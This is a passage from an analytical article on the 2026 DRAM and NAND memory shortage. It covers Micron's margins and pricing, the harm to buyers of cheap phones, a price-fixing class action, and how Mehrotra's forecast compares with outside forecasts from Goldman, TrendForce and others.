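Margins can also give a rough idea of how much prices have risen. If the cost per bit stays the same:

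new price ÷ old price = (1 − old margin) ÷ (1 − new margin)

The gross margin of Micron's automotive and embedded unit rose from 26% to 79% in the year to May 2026. By this formula, the unit's prices rose to about 3.5 times their earlier level, while revenue rose to 4.1 times, so most of the revenue growth came from price. Changes in costs or in the mix of products would alter the estimate, but not enough to make the increase small. Micron tries to limit shortages for carmakers, as Sadana explained in June, but it has still raised their prices.

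According to Morales's headline, the record margin was driving "over $53 billion in quarterly profit", which is easy to mistake for money Micron had already earned. The figure is the gross profit that Micron's guidance implied for the following quarter ($61.5 billion × 86.25% = $53.0 billion). In the article, Morales correctly described it as forecast gross profit. Gross profit is calculated before research, administration and tax. After $2.06 billion of operating expenses, about $51 billion would be left. Micron's forecast of $38.15 in earnings per share, on about 1.15 billion shares, implies a net profit of about $44 billion. This is $9 billion below the headline figure, but about 50% more than the $28.9 billion that S&P Global reported for Micron on the same adjusted basis for the quarter to 28 May.

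### Harm to consumers

By October 2026, the memory shortage had made consumer electronics more expensive. VGC reported that Microsoft had raised Xbox prices by $100 to $150 that summer and that Apple had raised prices across its products on the same day. Sony and Nintendo had also raised their console prices. Valve priced its Steam Machine, a small gaming computer, at more than $1,000 and said that its original goal was "no longer viable". Quintet noted that a Mac mini with every upgrade cost more than C$10,000 in Canada.

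Device makers choose their own prices, so these increases don't show how much of the extra money went to memory makers. But companies as large as Apple and Microsoft could not, or would not, absorb the cost.

Buyers of cheap devices are affected most. On 3 December 2026, Android Authority reported that IDC by then expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026. IDC expected shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14% each in 2026 and to fall again in 2027. It also expected shipments of phones priced under $200 to fall to about 180 million in 2027, down two-thirds from 533 million in 2025.

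Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone than of an expensive one. Suppose a $150 phone contains $20 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $60. If the price of memory triples and the makers pass on exactly the extra cost, the cheap phone rises by $40, or 27%, and the expensive one by $120, or 12%. At $190, the cheap phone is still under IDC's $200 line, but a phone that used to cost $170 is now above it.

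When the cheapest phones disappear, the average price rises even if no other phone costs more, so IDC's 29% figure overstates the increase for a typical model. It may understate the harm to someone who could only afford a $150 phone.

The industry may still take in more money overall. IDC's two figures for 2026 imply phone revenue will rise by about 11% (0.86 × 1.29 = 1.11). Micron also expected revenue from PCs and phones to grow in 2026 while shipments fell, because demand for expensive models was strong. Mehrotra said Micron focuses on this premium part of the market.

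Micron tells consumers that it did not cause the shortage, and PC Gamer summarized its position as denying blame for high prices. Tom's Guide reported that Christopher Moore, a Micron marketing vice president, told the technology site Wccftech that there was "not enough supply to go around". The shortage also affected much larger buyers, including Micron's key customers.

This explains why some buyers have to get less memory than they want, but Micron has some choice about which ones. At the end of 2025 it closed Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to concentrate on AI data centers. Consumers lose the chips Crucial would have sold if they go into servers, but not if they go into another company's laptops. Analysts cited in Michigan Public's *Memory loss* (2025) said that chipmakers had shifted production towards AI memory and left fewer chips for PCs and phones. Because of the HBM trade ratio,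 the shift takes more memory from other buyers than it gives AI companies.

With a fifth of the DRAM market, Micron could have reduced the harm to consumers somewhat by keeping more wafers for consumer products. Preventing the harm would have required far more memory than Micron makes, and its rivals would still have had a strong incentive to sell to the highest bidders.

### The price-fixing lawsuit

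Plaintiffs in a US class action make the more serious charge that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron worked together to fix DRAM prices and reduce supply. According to the complaint, as quoted by VGC, the companies "simultaneously cut production, coordinated a pivot to HBM" and abandoned DDR3 and DDR4, two older types of DRAM. The case was still pending when VGC reported on it on 2 October 2026. Micron has publicly attributed high prices to demand exceeding supply, which would also be a defense in court if the evidence supports it.

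The suspicion has some basis in the makers' history. In the 2000s, Samsung, Hynix (now SK hynix), Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices. Micron employees had taken part too, but the company avoided prosecution by cooperating with the government. A later class action accused Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of restricting supply in 2016 and 2017. A federal judge dismissed the suit, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022.

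That suit failed because American law forbids competitors to agree on prices or output but allows them to make similar decisions independently. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct is not enough and that plaintiffs must also allege facts that point to an agreement, such as messages between the companies or decisions that would have made no sense for a maker acting alone.

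Scarcity can raise prices steeply without any agreement. In this invented example, each group of buyers has a highest price it will pay.

| Buyers | Highest price per unit | Units wanted in year 1 | Units wanted in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centers | $40 | 50 | 100 |
| Other servers | $25 | 30 | 30 |
| Premium PCs and phones | $18 | 20 | 20 |
| Cheap phones | $10 | 20 | 20 |

In the first year makers produce 120 units, and at $10 every buyer gets what it wants. In the second year they produce 145 units, 21% more, but buyers would take 170 at the old price, so buyers bid against one another until the price reaches $18. AI data centers and other servers then take 130 units, makers of premium devices get 15 of the 20 they want, and makers of cheap phones get none. The price has risen 80%, although every maker sold all it could produce and none spoke to a rival. A maker that kept charging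 $10 would not have enough memory for everyone who wanted it, and some buyers would resell theirs for $18.

The same example shows why collusion would be tempting. If the makers together held back 15 of the 145 units, they could charge $25 instead of $18 and raise their revenue from $2,610 to $3,250. A maker with a fifth of the market would lose by holding back all 15 units alone, because its revenue would fall from $522 (29 units at $18) to $350 (14 units at $25). A maker with 38% of the market, which is Samsung's share of DRAM revenue, would roughly break even. A small maker holding back memory it could sell at a profit would therefore be better evidence of an agreement than a high price would be.

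The complaint tries to supply such evidence. It says the makers kept moving capacity to "less-profitable-per-die HBM" while conventional DRAM was scarce. Micron confirmed in September that HBM still had the lower margin, so the argument has a factual basis. A maker interested only in that quarter's profit would have moved wafers back to conventional DRAM.

But a maker acting alone could also have good reasons to stay with HBM. It agrees to HBM sales up to a year ahead, and conventional DRAM became more profitable only after prices jumped. If it broke an agreement with a large AI customer, it could lose business for years. Micron also expects HBM demand to grow faster through 2028 and the difference in margins to narrow.

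The claim that the makers cut production fits 2023 better than 2026. Micron cut back in 2023, but it was selling memory for less than it cost to make, which was reason enough to cut without an agreement with other makers. In September 2026, Micron expected the industry to ship about 25% more DRAM in bits that year than in 2025. Total shipments can rise while older products are in short supply, so this does not answer the complaint about DDR3 and DDR4. Micron's production of DDR4 in Virginia is evidence against a complete exit, although it mainly serves makers of cars and industrial, medical and defense equipment.

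Three companies that share most of a market can also keep supply low without a secret agreement. Each can hear the others' building plans on earnings calls and decide it is safe to build slowly too. When Mehrotra tells investors that supply will be tight through 2028, Samsung and SK hynix also learn that Micron does not expect to oversupply the market. Buyers may suffer as they would under a cartel, but the plaintiffs would have a much harder case to prove. Micron's plan to double its capital expenditure makes such restraint less likely, at least since spring 2026.

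### Elon Musk's exception for Micron

Musk, whose companies buy large amounts of AI hardware, accused memory makers of "extortionate" pricing but made an exception for Micron. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk calls out memory makers over 'extortionate' chip pricing*, Musk thought Micron was wisely trying to win customers' long-term loyalty. The site objected that Micron was making 90% margins on consumer memory.

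Musk and Tom's Hardware could both be right, because Micron's customers buy on different terms. A large buyer with an SCA has a price ceiling and a guaranteed volume. If the market price later doubles, a customer paying the ceiling has good reason to feel loyal. Someone buying memory for a home computer has no such contract and pays the current market price.

At an 87% gross margin, Micron's average for all products, memory that costs $10 to make sells for about $77. At 90%, it sells for $100, or 30% more. Any extra cost of selling consumer products in small quantities would explain little of the gap, because gross margin leaves out most selling costs.

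An 87% margin is also very high for a company that Musk singled out for restraint. Micron may charge its contract customers less than its rivals would, but the average customer still pays almost eight times what the memory costs to make. Musk's praise is therefore better evidence of how Micron compares with other sellers than of whether its prices are low. As a buyer, Musk also has an interest in encouraging one supplier to charge less than the others.

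### Mehrotra's defense

Mehrotra had answered complaints about prices in the CNBC interview of 30 June 2026, three months before the September call. He blamed the shortage partly on customers, arguing that they had forced prices down in 2023 and left memory makers unable to invest in the factories that the world needed by 2026.

The first part of this agrees with Micron's accounts, which show losses and a sharp cut in capital expenditure in fiscal 2023.

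Blaming customers is harder to accept, because they could force prices down only when memory makers had produced too much and were competing to sell it. The makers had also misjudged demand, and they chose how much to build before the downturn. The 2023 collapse is a problem for Micron's critics too, since three makers running an effective cartel would probably not have let prices fall so far below cost.

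Large cloud and device companies bargained hard over memory prices in 2023, but the people paying more in 2026 are not necessarily the same buyers. Many consumers benefited at the time from cheap memory in PCs and phones, but someone buying a first phone in 2027 did not.

The defense is even weaker as a justification for 2026 prices, because Micron was earning far more than it needed for investment. Its operations brought in $44 billion of cash in the quarter to 3 September. If it had sold the same memory at half the price, revenue would have been $27 billion lower, leaving about $17 billion of cash even without counting the lower tax bill. That would have covered its planned spending on factories and equipment, which was about $25 billion over the next half-year, or $12.5 billion a quarter.

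A memory maker needs large profits in good years to get through bad ones, and Mehrotra could say so in reply. But Micron's free cash flow of $33.2 billion in this one quarter was more than four times its capital expenditure in all of fiscal 2023. Micron also intends to return its excess cash to shareholders over time instead of keeping it for the next downturn.

Lower prices would not have ended the shortage. Micron's fabs could not have produced more memory that quarter at any price, and cheaper memory would have attracted more buyers. Contract customers might have passed some of the savings on to phone and console buyers, or kept the money.

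## How the forecast stands up to outside evidence

Sanjay Mehrotra gains when buyers expect scarcity, because they sign longer contracts and pay deposits. He probably believes his forecast, though, since the law does not protect a forecast that the speaker knows to be false, and Micron is doubling its capital expenditure partly because of this one. However, under his leadership Micron has twice been slow to see a downturn coming.

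### Mehrotra's record before two downturns

In May 2018 Micron announced that it would buy back $10 billion of its shares, and on 20 September it reported record quarterly revenue of $8.44 billion. Mehrotra spoke of strong long-term demand, and the company forecast revenue of about $8.1 billion for the next quarter, a 4% fall. In the quarter that ended in May 2019, revenue was $4.79 billion, 43% below the record.

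The next downturn came just as quickly. On 29 March 2022, Mehrotra said Micron was on track for record revenue in fiscal 2022. On 30 June, he told investors that demand had recently weakened, and Micron forecast revenue of $7.2 billion for a quarter in which analysts had expected about $9 billion. Revenue that quarter was $6.64 billion, and two quarters later it was $3.69 billion. Fiscal 2022 revenue still set a record, by about 1%, because most of the year came before demand weakened.

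Both times Micron was forecasting only a few months ahead and still underestimated the drop. The September 2026 forecast covers 27 months. In 2025 and 2026 Micron repeatedly underestimated its own sales. Its forecasts seem to follow current orders, which makes them least reliable when the market turns.

The forecast can also affect supply itself. Customers who believe it order early, which makes memory scarcer at first. But rivals who believe it build more fabs, and device makers design products that need less memory, so supply may later be looser than if Mehrotra had not made the forecast.

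### Forecasts from outside Micron

Outside forecasters agreed with Micron in the summer of 2026. In July the bank UBS forecast that memory demand would outpace supply by 17 percentage points through 2027 (Zafar, 2026, *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply*). UBS has also forecast that DRAM will remain in short supply until at least mid-2028 and NAND until at least the end of 2027. In September the module maker Team Group expected the imbalance to worsen in 2027 (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*).

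Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors were already asking in July whether record spending on AI data centers would lead to an oversupply of DRAM. Chiang (2026) reported in September that the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027.

By late November there were more doubters. The Goldman Sachs and BNP Paribas forecasts in the table come from 陳 (2026), in *高盛：記憶體明年最缺 2028恐跌2成*, and Counterpoint's from 황 (2026), in *2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어*. TrendForce's November forecasts come from すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). The forecasts by GF Securities, a Chinese broker, come from 金融界's *广发证券（香港）下调2027年DRAM合约价格涨幅预期，2028年基准情景常规DRAM价格或较2027年跌50%* (2026).

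| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July | UBS | demand outpaces supply by 17 points through 2027 |
| September | Team Group | imbalance worsens in 2027 |
| September | Sigmaintell | gap narrows significantly in 2027; possible pullback in 2029 |
| 30 September | TrendForce | fourth-quarter contract prices up 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for NAND |
| 22 October | Counterpoint | prices stable through 2027, then down 20–30% in 2028 |
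| 23 November | Goldman Sachs | DRAM shortage peaks in 2027 and nearly disappears in 2028 |
| Late November | BNP Paribas | supply and demand close to balance as early as mid-2027 |
| 25–27 November | TrendForce | DRAM short throughout 2027, prices falling from early 2028; NAND oversupplied in 2027 |
| Late November | GF Securities | conventional DRAM prices halve in 2028 |

Most earlier industry forecasts had supply and demand balancing in 2028, so the November forecasts partly return to an older view. Micron's competitors don't help settle the question. Morales (2026), in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, contrasts TrendForce's view with that of the memory makers as a group, and Samsung and SK hynix, like Micron, benefit when customers fear running out.

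Goldman's report is the best check on Mehrotra's forecast because it estimates the size of the DRAM shortage in each year. The 2027 supply figure below can be calculated from the others.

| Year | Growth in demand | Growth in supply | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33% | – | 4.1% |
| 2027 | 24% | about 23% | 5.1% |
| 2028 | 17% | 22% | 1.2% |

On these figures, Mehrotra is right that 2027 will be tighter than 2026, and Goldman calls 2027 the tightest year in more than 15 years. But "much tighter" overstates a difference of one percentage point. On the same figures, he is wrong about 2028, when the shortfall would be less than a third of its 2026 size.

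Goldman and Micron expect about the same growth in supply, so they disagree about demand. With Goldman's supply figures, demand would have to grow by about 21% in 2028, instead of the 17% Goldman forecasts, to leave the market as tight as in 2026. It would have to grow by about 26% to double the 2026 shortfall. An error of four points would not be unusual, since Goldman raised its estimates of demand growth in the same report by five points for 2026 and four points for 2027. It lowered its estimate for 2028 from 19% to 17%.

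Goldman's 4.1% shortfall also means that customers received about 96% of the memory they wanted in 2026, while Micron has put the figure at between half and two-thirds. Inflated orders could explain part of this difference. Goldman may also leave out buyers already priced out of the market, and it covers the whole industry, while Micron was describing its own customers. UBS's 17 points are hard to reconcile with Goldman's figures too, so the two banks probably measure demand differently. Seeing which way one forecaster's figures are moving is more informative than comparing the levels of two forecasters.

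Goldman expects SK hynix's conventional DRAM prices to rise by 32% in 2027 and fall by 19% in 2028, which would leave them about 7% above their 2026 average. A buyer could therefore find memory easier to get in 2028 than in 2026 and still pay more for it.

GF Securities' main scenario has conventional DRAM falling from $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028. The price falls to $4 in its bad scenario and $12 in its good one, and even the fall to $12 is steeper than in Goldman's main forecast. Counterpoint expects prices to fall 20–30% but does not call this a glut. It expects prices to return to normal as makers move memory from servers back to phones, cars and other products.

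These forecasters have also missed badly. On 2 February 2026, TrendForce raised its forecast for the first-quarter increase in DRAM contract prices from the 55–60% it had expected a month earlier to 90–95%, in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). In May, *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) put the whole memory market in 2027 at about $1.28 trillion. TrendForce's November forecast was $1.15 trillion for DRAM and $419 billion for NAND. This was a cut from its estimates made since May, as headlines reported, but the total is still about 23% above the May figure.

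### What slower price increases mean

TrendForce's successive forecasts for conventional DRAM show the slowdown. *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) gives the second-quarter figure, TrendForce's summer survey gives the third-quarter figure, and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives the figures for 2027. The last column shows the price implied by the midpoint of each range.

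| Quarter | Forecast increase | Price (end of 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2026 | 90–95% | 193 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 58–63% | 309 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 13–18% | 357 |
| Fourth quarter 2026 | 10–15% | 401 |
| First quarter 2027 | 5–10% | 432 |
| Second quarter 2027 | 3–8% | 455 |
| Third quarter 2027 | 0–5% | 467 |
| Fourth quarter 2027 | 0–5% | 478 |

A 12.5% increase in the fourth quarter of 2026, though much smaller than the earlier one of more than 90%, adds about 45 to a price that was 100 a year earlier.

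Price increases can also slow while a shortage continues. Suppose makers can ship 100 units, customers want 130 at $10, and contracts cap the price at $10. The price stops rising, but buyers are still 30 units short. Something similar was happening in server memory. In July, TrendForce reported in *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) that multiyear agreements with American cloud companies restricted price increases. 蘇 (2026) reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that server DRAM was still in short supply in the fourth quarter, and that the price ranges in long-term contracts kept some sellers' increases below the market average.

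Without a cap, the price in the example might rise to $12, at which customers want only 100 units. It then stops rising because there is no longer a shortage at the current price. PC and phone makers were closer to this situation. By the summer, TrendForce had found that they were reaching the limit of what they could afford.

Prices outside long-term contracts are therefore the better guide, and in November they suggested some easing. すまほん!! reported that buyers in the spot market for consumer DRAM preferred to use up their stocks rather than buy more. Spot prices usually lead contract prices by one to two quarters, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. In August it put the chance that contract prices for DRAM and NAND together would fall at 10% by about April 2027 and 25% by July.

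But some buyers outside the contracts could not get memory at all. Han (2026) reported on 27 October, in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, that makers were restricting shipments, which was worsening DRAM shortages even as price growth slowed. Industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. That could describe the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements, but it can hardly describe the makers' total output, which was growing. For example, if makers sell 50 of 100 units outside such agreements one year and 30 of 120 the next, the uncommitted supply falls by 40% even though output grows.

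Figures for contract prices also vary by source. Reports that TrendForce cited in October put the increase in DRAM contract prices at about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). The 40% probably covers only some products, because worldwide DRAM revenue rose by 24.5% in the third quarter. An average price increase of 40% would mean makers shipped 11% fewer bits.

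### What happened when Chinese buyers cut their orders

Early in the fourth quarter, some Chinese cloud companies reduced the server DRAM they planned to buy for 2027 outside their long-term agreements. North American cloud companies quickly bought that supply, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. This is stronger evidence of a DRAM shortage than any survey of what customers say they want, because the North American companies ordered the memory at 2026 prices. They may have wanted some of it as a reserve.

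In NAND, Chinese cloud companies also cut their 2027 orders for data center drives in the middle of the quarter, partly because they could not get enough AI processors and already had large stocks, but here the cuts were larger than the extra orders from North America.

TrendForce expects NAND makers to produce 25–30% more bits in 2027. It expects contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter, and to fall for all products from the second. Its forecast of 29% revenue growth is consistent with this. With roughly 27% more bits, that growth would leave the average price for 2027 almost the same as for 2026. Since prices rose throughout 2026, they would have to fall during 2027 to produce that average.

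TrendForce's NAND forecast contradicts Mehrotra more directly than its DRAM forecast does, because he said that memory and storage would both be much tighter in 2027. Micron also expects NAND supply to grow by a mid-20s percentage, close to TrendForce's figure, so the disagreement is again mostly about demand. Buyers will know within months which NAND forecast is closer.

### AI spending

A cut in AI spending is the largest risk to the forecast because data centers now buy more than half of all memory. In August TrendForce expected the largest cloud companies to increase capital expenditure by 98% in 2026 and a further 50% in 2027, in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026). It expected memory to take up 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. With their 2025 spending set at 100, this means:

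| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital expenditure | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

Under TrendForce's August assumptions, cloud companies would have to more than double their spending on memory in 2027 while spending 9% less on everything else, including processors and buildings. They are unlikely to do this, because memory is no use to them without processors. Either they will have to spend even more in total, or memory will cost less than TrendForce assumed. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of DRAM prices.

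The big technology companies would find it difficult to spend much more. Counterpoint estimates that they put more than 80% of the cash from their operations into capital expenditure, up from less than 50% in the past. Microsoft puts in 96%. Counterpoint thinks growth in their capital expenditure could slow in 2027 and come close to zero in 2028. A company with a flat memory budget could still buy 25% more bits, slightly more than the expected growth in supply, but only if prices fell by 20%.

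TrendForce said in November that companies were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 for several reasons, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Changes in American policy could slow data center construction, and Nvidia might change how it finances neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. TrendForce also cited restrictions on the flow of advanced chips. It did not yet know how much these factors would affect demand, so it published two scenarios. In the milder one, DRAM contract prices start to fall in the first quarter of 2028. In the worse one, server makers cut orders, companies reduce their inventories, and prices start to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027.

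### Using less memory

Higher prices give buyers a reason to install less memory, and some cloud providers had already moved to smaller server modules. Makers raised the share of these modules in their output, but 蘇 reported that limited components, packaging capacity and fab flexibility kept them from meeting customer demand. Buyers who order smaller modules may therefore still have to wait for them.

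PC and phone makers are cutting back more clearly. TrendForce expects them to reduce storage per device to avoid raising prices further. Goldman cut its forecasts of PC demand for DRAM in 2027 and 2028 by 8–10% and of phone demand by 3–7%. But it raised its forecasts of server demand by 17% and 18%, and because servers use more DRAM, it still expects total demand to grow. So far, these cuts have freed memory for data centers without ending the shortage.

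AI developers can also design models that need less memory. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a design that cut the KV cache, the stored context of a conversation, by 93% compared with its earlier model. Memory demand still boomed over the next two years, as companies used AI more and gave models longer contexts. Goldman expects demand for server DRAM other than HBM to grow by 63% in 2026.

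Past growth does not guarantee that savings will lead to more use. If operators halve the memory each request needs, the number of requests has to double to keep memory demand steady. Operators also have far more reason to look for savings when memory takes up half or more of their capital expenditure. A new memory-saving method could spread much faster than a manufacturer can build a fab, because operators can often install it on machines they already own.

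### More supply than Micron expects

Goldman expects the Chinese maker CXMT to increase its output in bits by 48% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028. If CXMT's share of bits is close to its 9% share of DRAM revenue, its growth in 2027 and 2028 adds about 7% to world supply, or roughly a seventh of the supply growth that Goldman expects over those two years. If CXMT's output grew by 48% in 2028 instead of 32%, the extra memory would be enough to close the 1.2% shortfall that remains in Goldman's forecast. CXMT's customers are mostly PC and phone makers, but buying from CXMT reduces how much memory they need from Samsung or Micron.

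CXMT is also working on a denser 4F² memory cell, which takes up a third less area than the usual 6F² cell at the same feature size. In October 第一财经 reported that CXMT was close to introducing it and was aiming at server memory. Micron's technology chief said that Micron had studied the design for 20 years and saw no workable way to keep shrinking it. That skepticism is informed by Micron's deep experience of the problem, but it isn't neutral, because Micron competes with CXMT.

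Makers could also produce more bits by using fewer wafers for HBM. TrendForce expects the latest HBM to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. GF Securities puts conventional DRAM at $16 per gigabyte that year. At an HBM trade ratio of three, the capacity used for one gigabyte of HBM could instead produce three gigabytes of conventional DRAM, which would bring in $48. The two prices come from different firms and the comparison is rough, but on these numbers makers would earn more by shifting wafers away from HBM.

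### Orders that buyers could cancel

Some buying in late 2026 was precautionary. PC makers kept ordering DRAM actively in the fourth quarter, even though they expected expensive memory to hurt laptop sales, because they thought supply would stay tight in 2027. Mehrotra's forecast helps sustain these orders, but they could fall quickly if buyers stop believing it.

Chinese buyers cut purchases outside long-term agreements because they lacked processors, and other buyers bought more DRAM, so the cuts do not look like a mass cancellation of duplicate orders. TrendForce described the slowdown in DRAM purchases across the supply chain as slight. In 2018 and 2022, however, Micron's revenue was also close to its peak a few months before it collapsed, so a slight slowdown in November 2026 offers little reassurance about 2028.

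### Markets since the September call

24/7 Wall St. (December 2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Micron fell 11% on 24 November, to $629.79, after BNP Paribas analyst Karl Ackerman downgraded it and cut his price target from $1,700 to $775. Ackerman expected new capacity to start arriving in 2027, saw weaker demand for PCs and phones, and was unsure how much cloud companies would invest in 2028.

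At that price, Micron's shares cost only about four times a year's earnings at the rate the company had forecast for the autumn quarter, so investors must expect its profits to fall sharply. That doesn't necessarily mean they expect a glut in 2027, because a share price depends on profits over many years.

Goldman's treatment of SK hynix shows that a valuation can change a lot without much new information about supply. Goldman cut its target for the shares by 43% but its estimate of 2028 earnings by only 22%, and it still recommended buying them. In its report of 23 November, it stressed that it had reassessed 2028 and was not pessimistic about 2027. GF Securities also remained positive about the three big DRAM makers after lowering its price forecasts, according to 金融界's *广发证券下修明年DRAM涨价幅度预测，但仍看多三大原厂* (2026).

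Shares also fall for reasons unrelated to memory, such as higher interest rates or investors selling whatever has risen most. Share prices don't measure how much of a customer's order Micron fills, but they do show that many investors, with their own money at risk, doubt the high profits will last.

Nvidia's results gave the forecast some support. On 17 November the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, with about 93% of it from data centers (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, November 2026). Demand for the HBM in its accelerators was therefore still strong that autumn. The results don't show whether Nvidia's customers will keep buying at this rate in 2028.

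Some of those customers pay with borrowed money. In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, November 2026, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, enough to buy less than five months of the world's DRAM at third-quarter prices. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. If lenders became more cautious, cloud companies could cut their memory orders before most of Micron's new fabs produced their first wafers.
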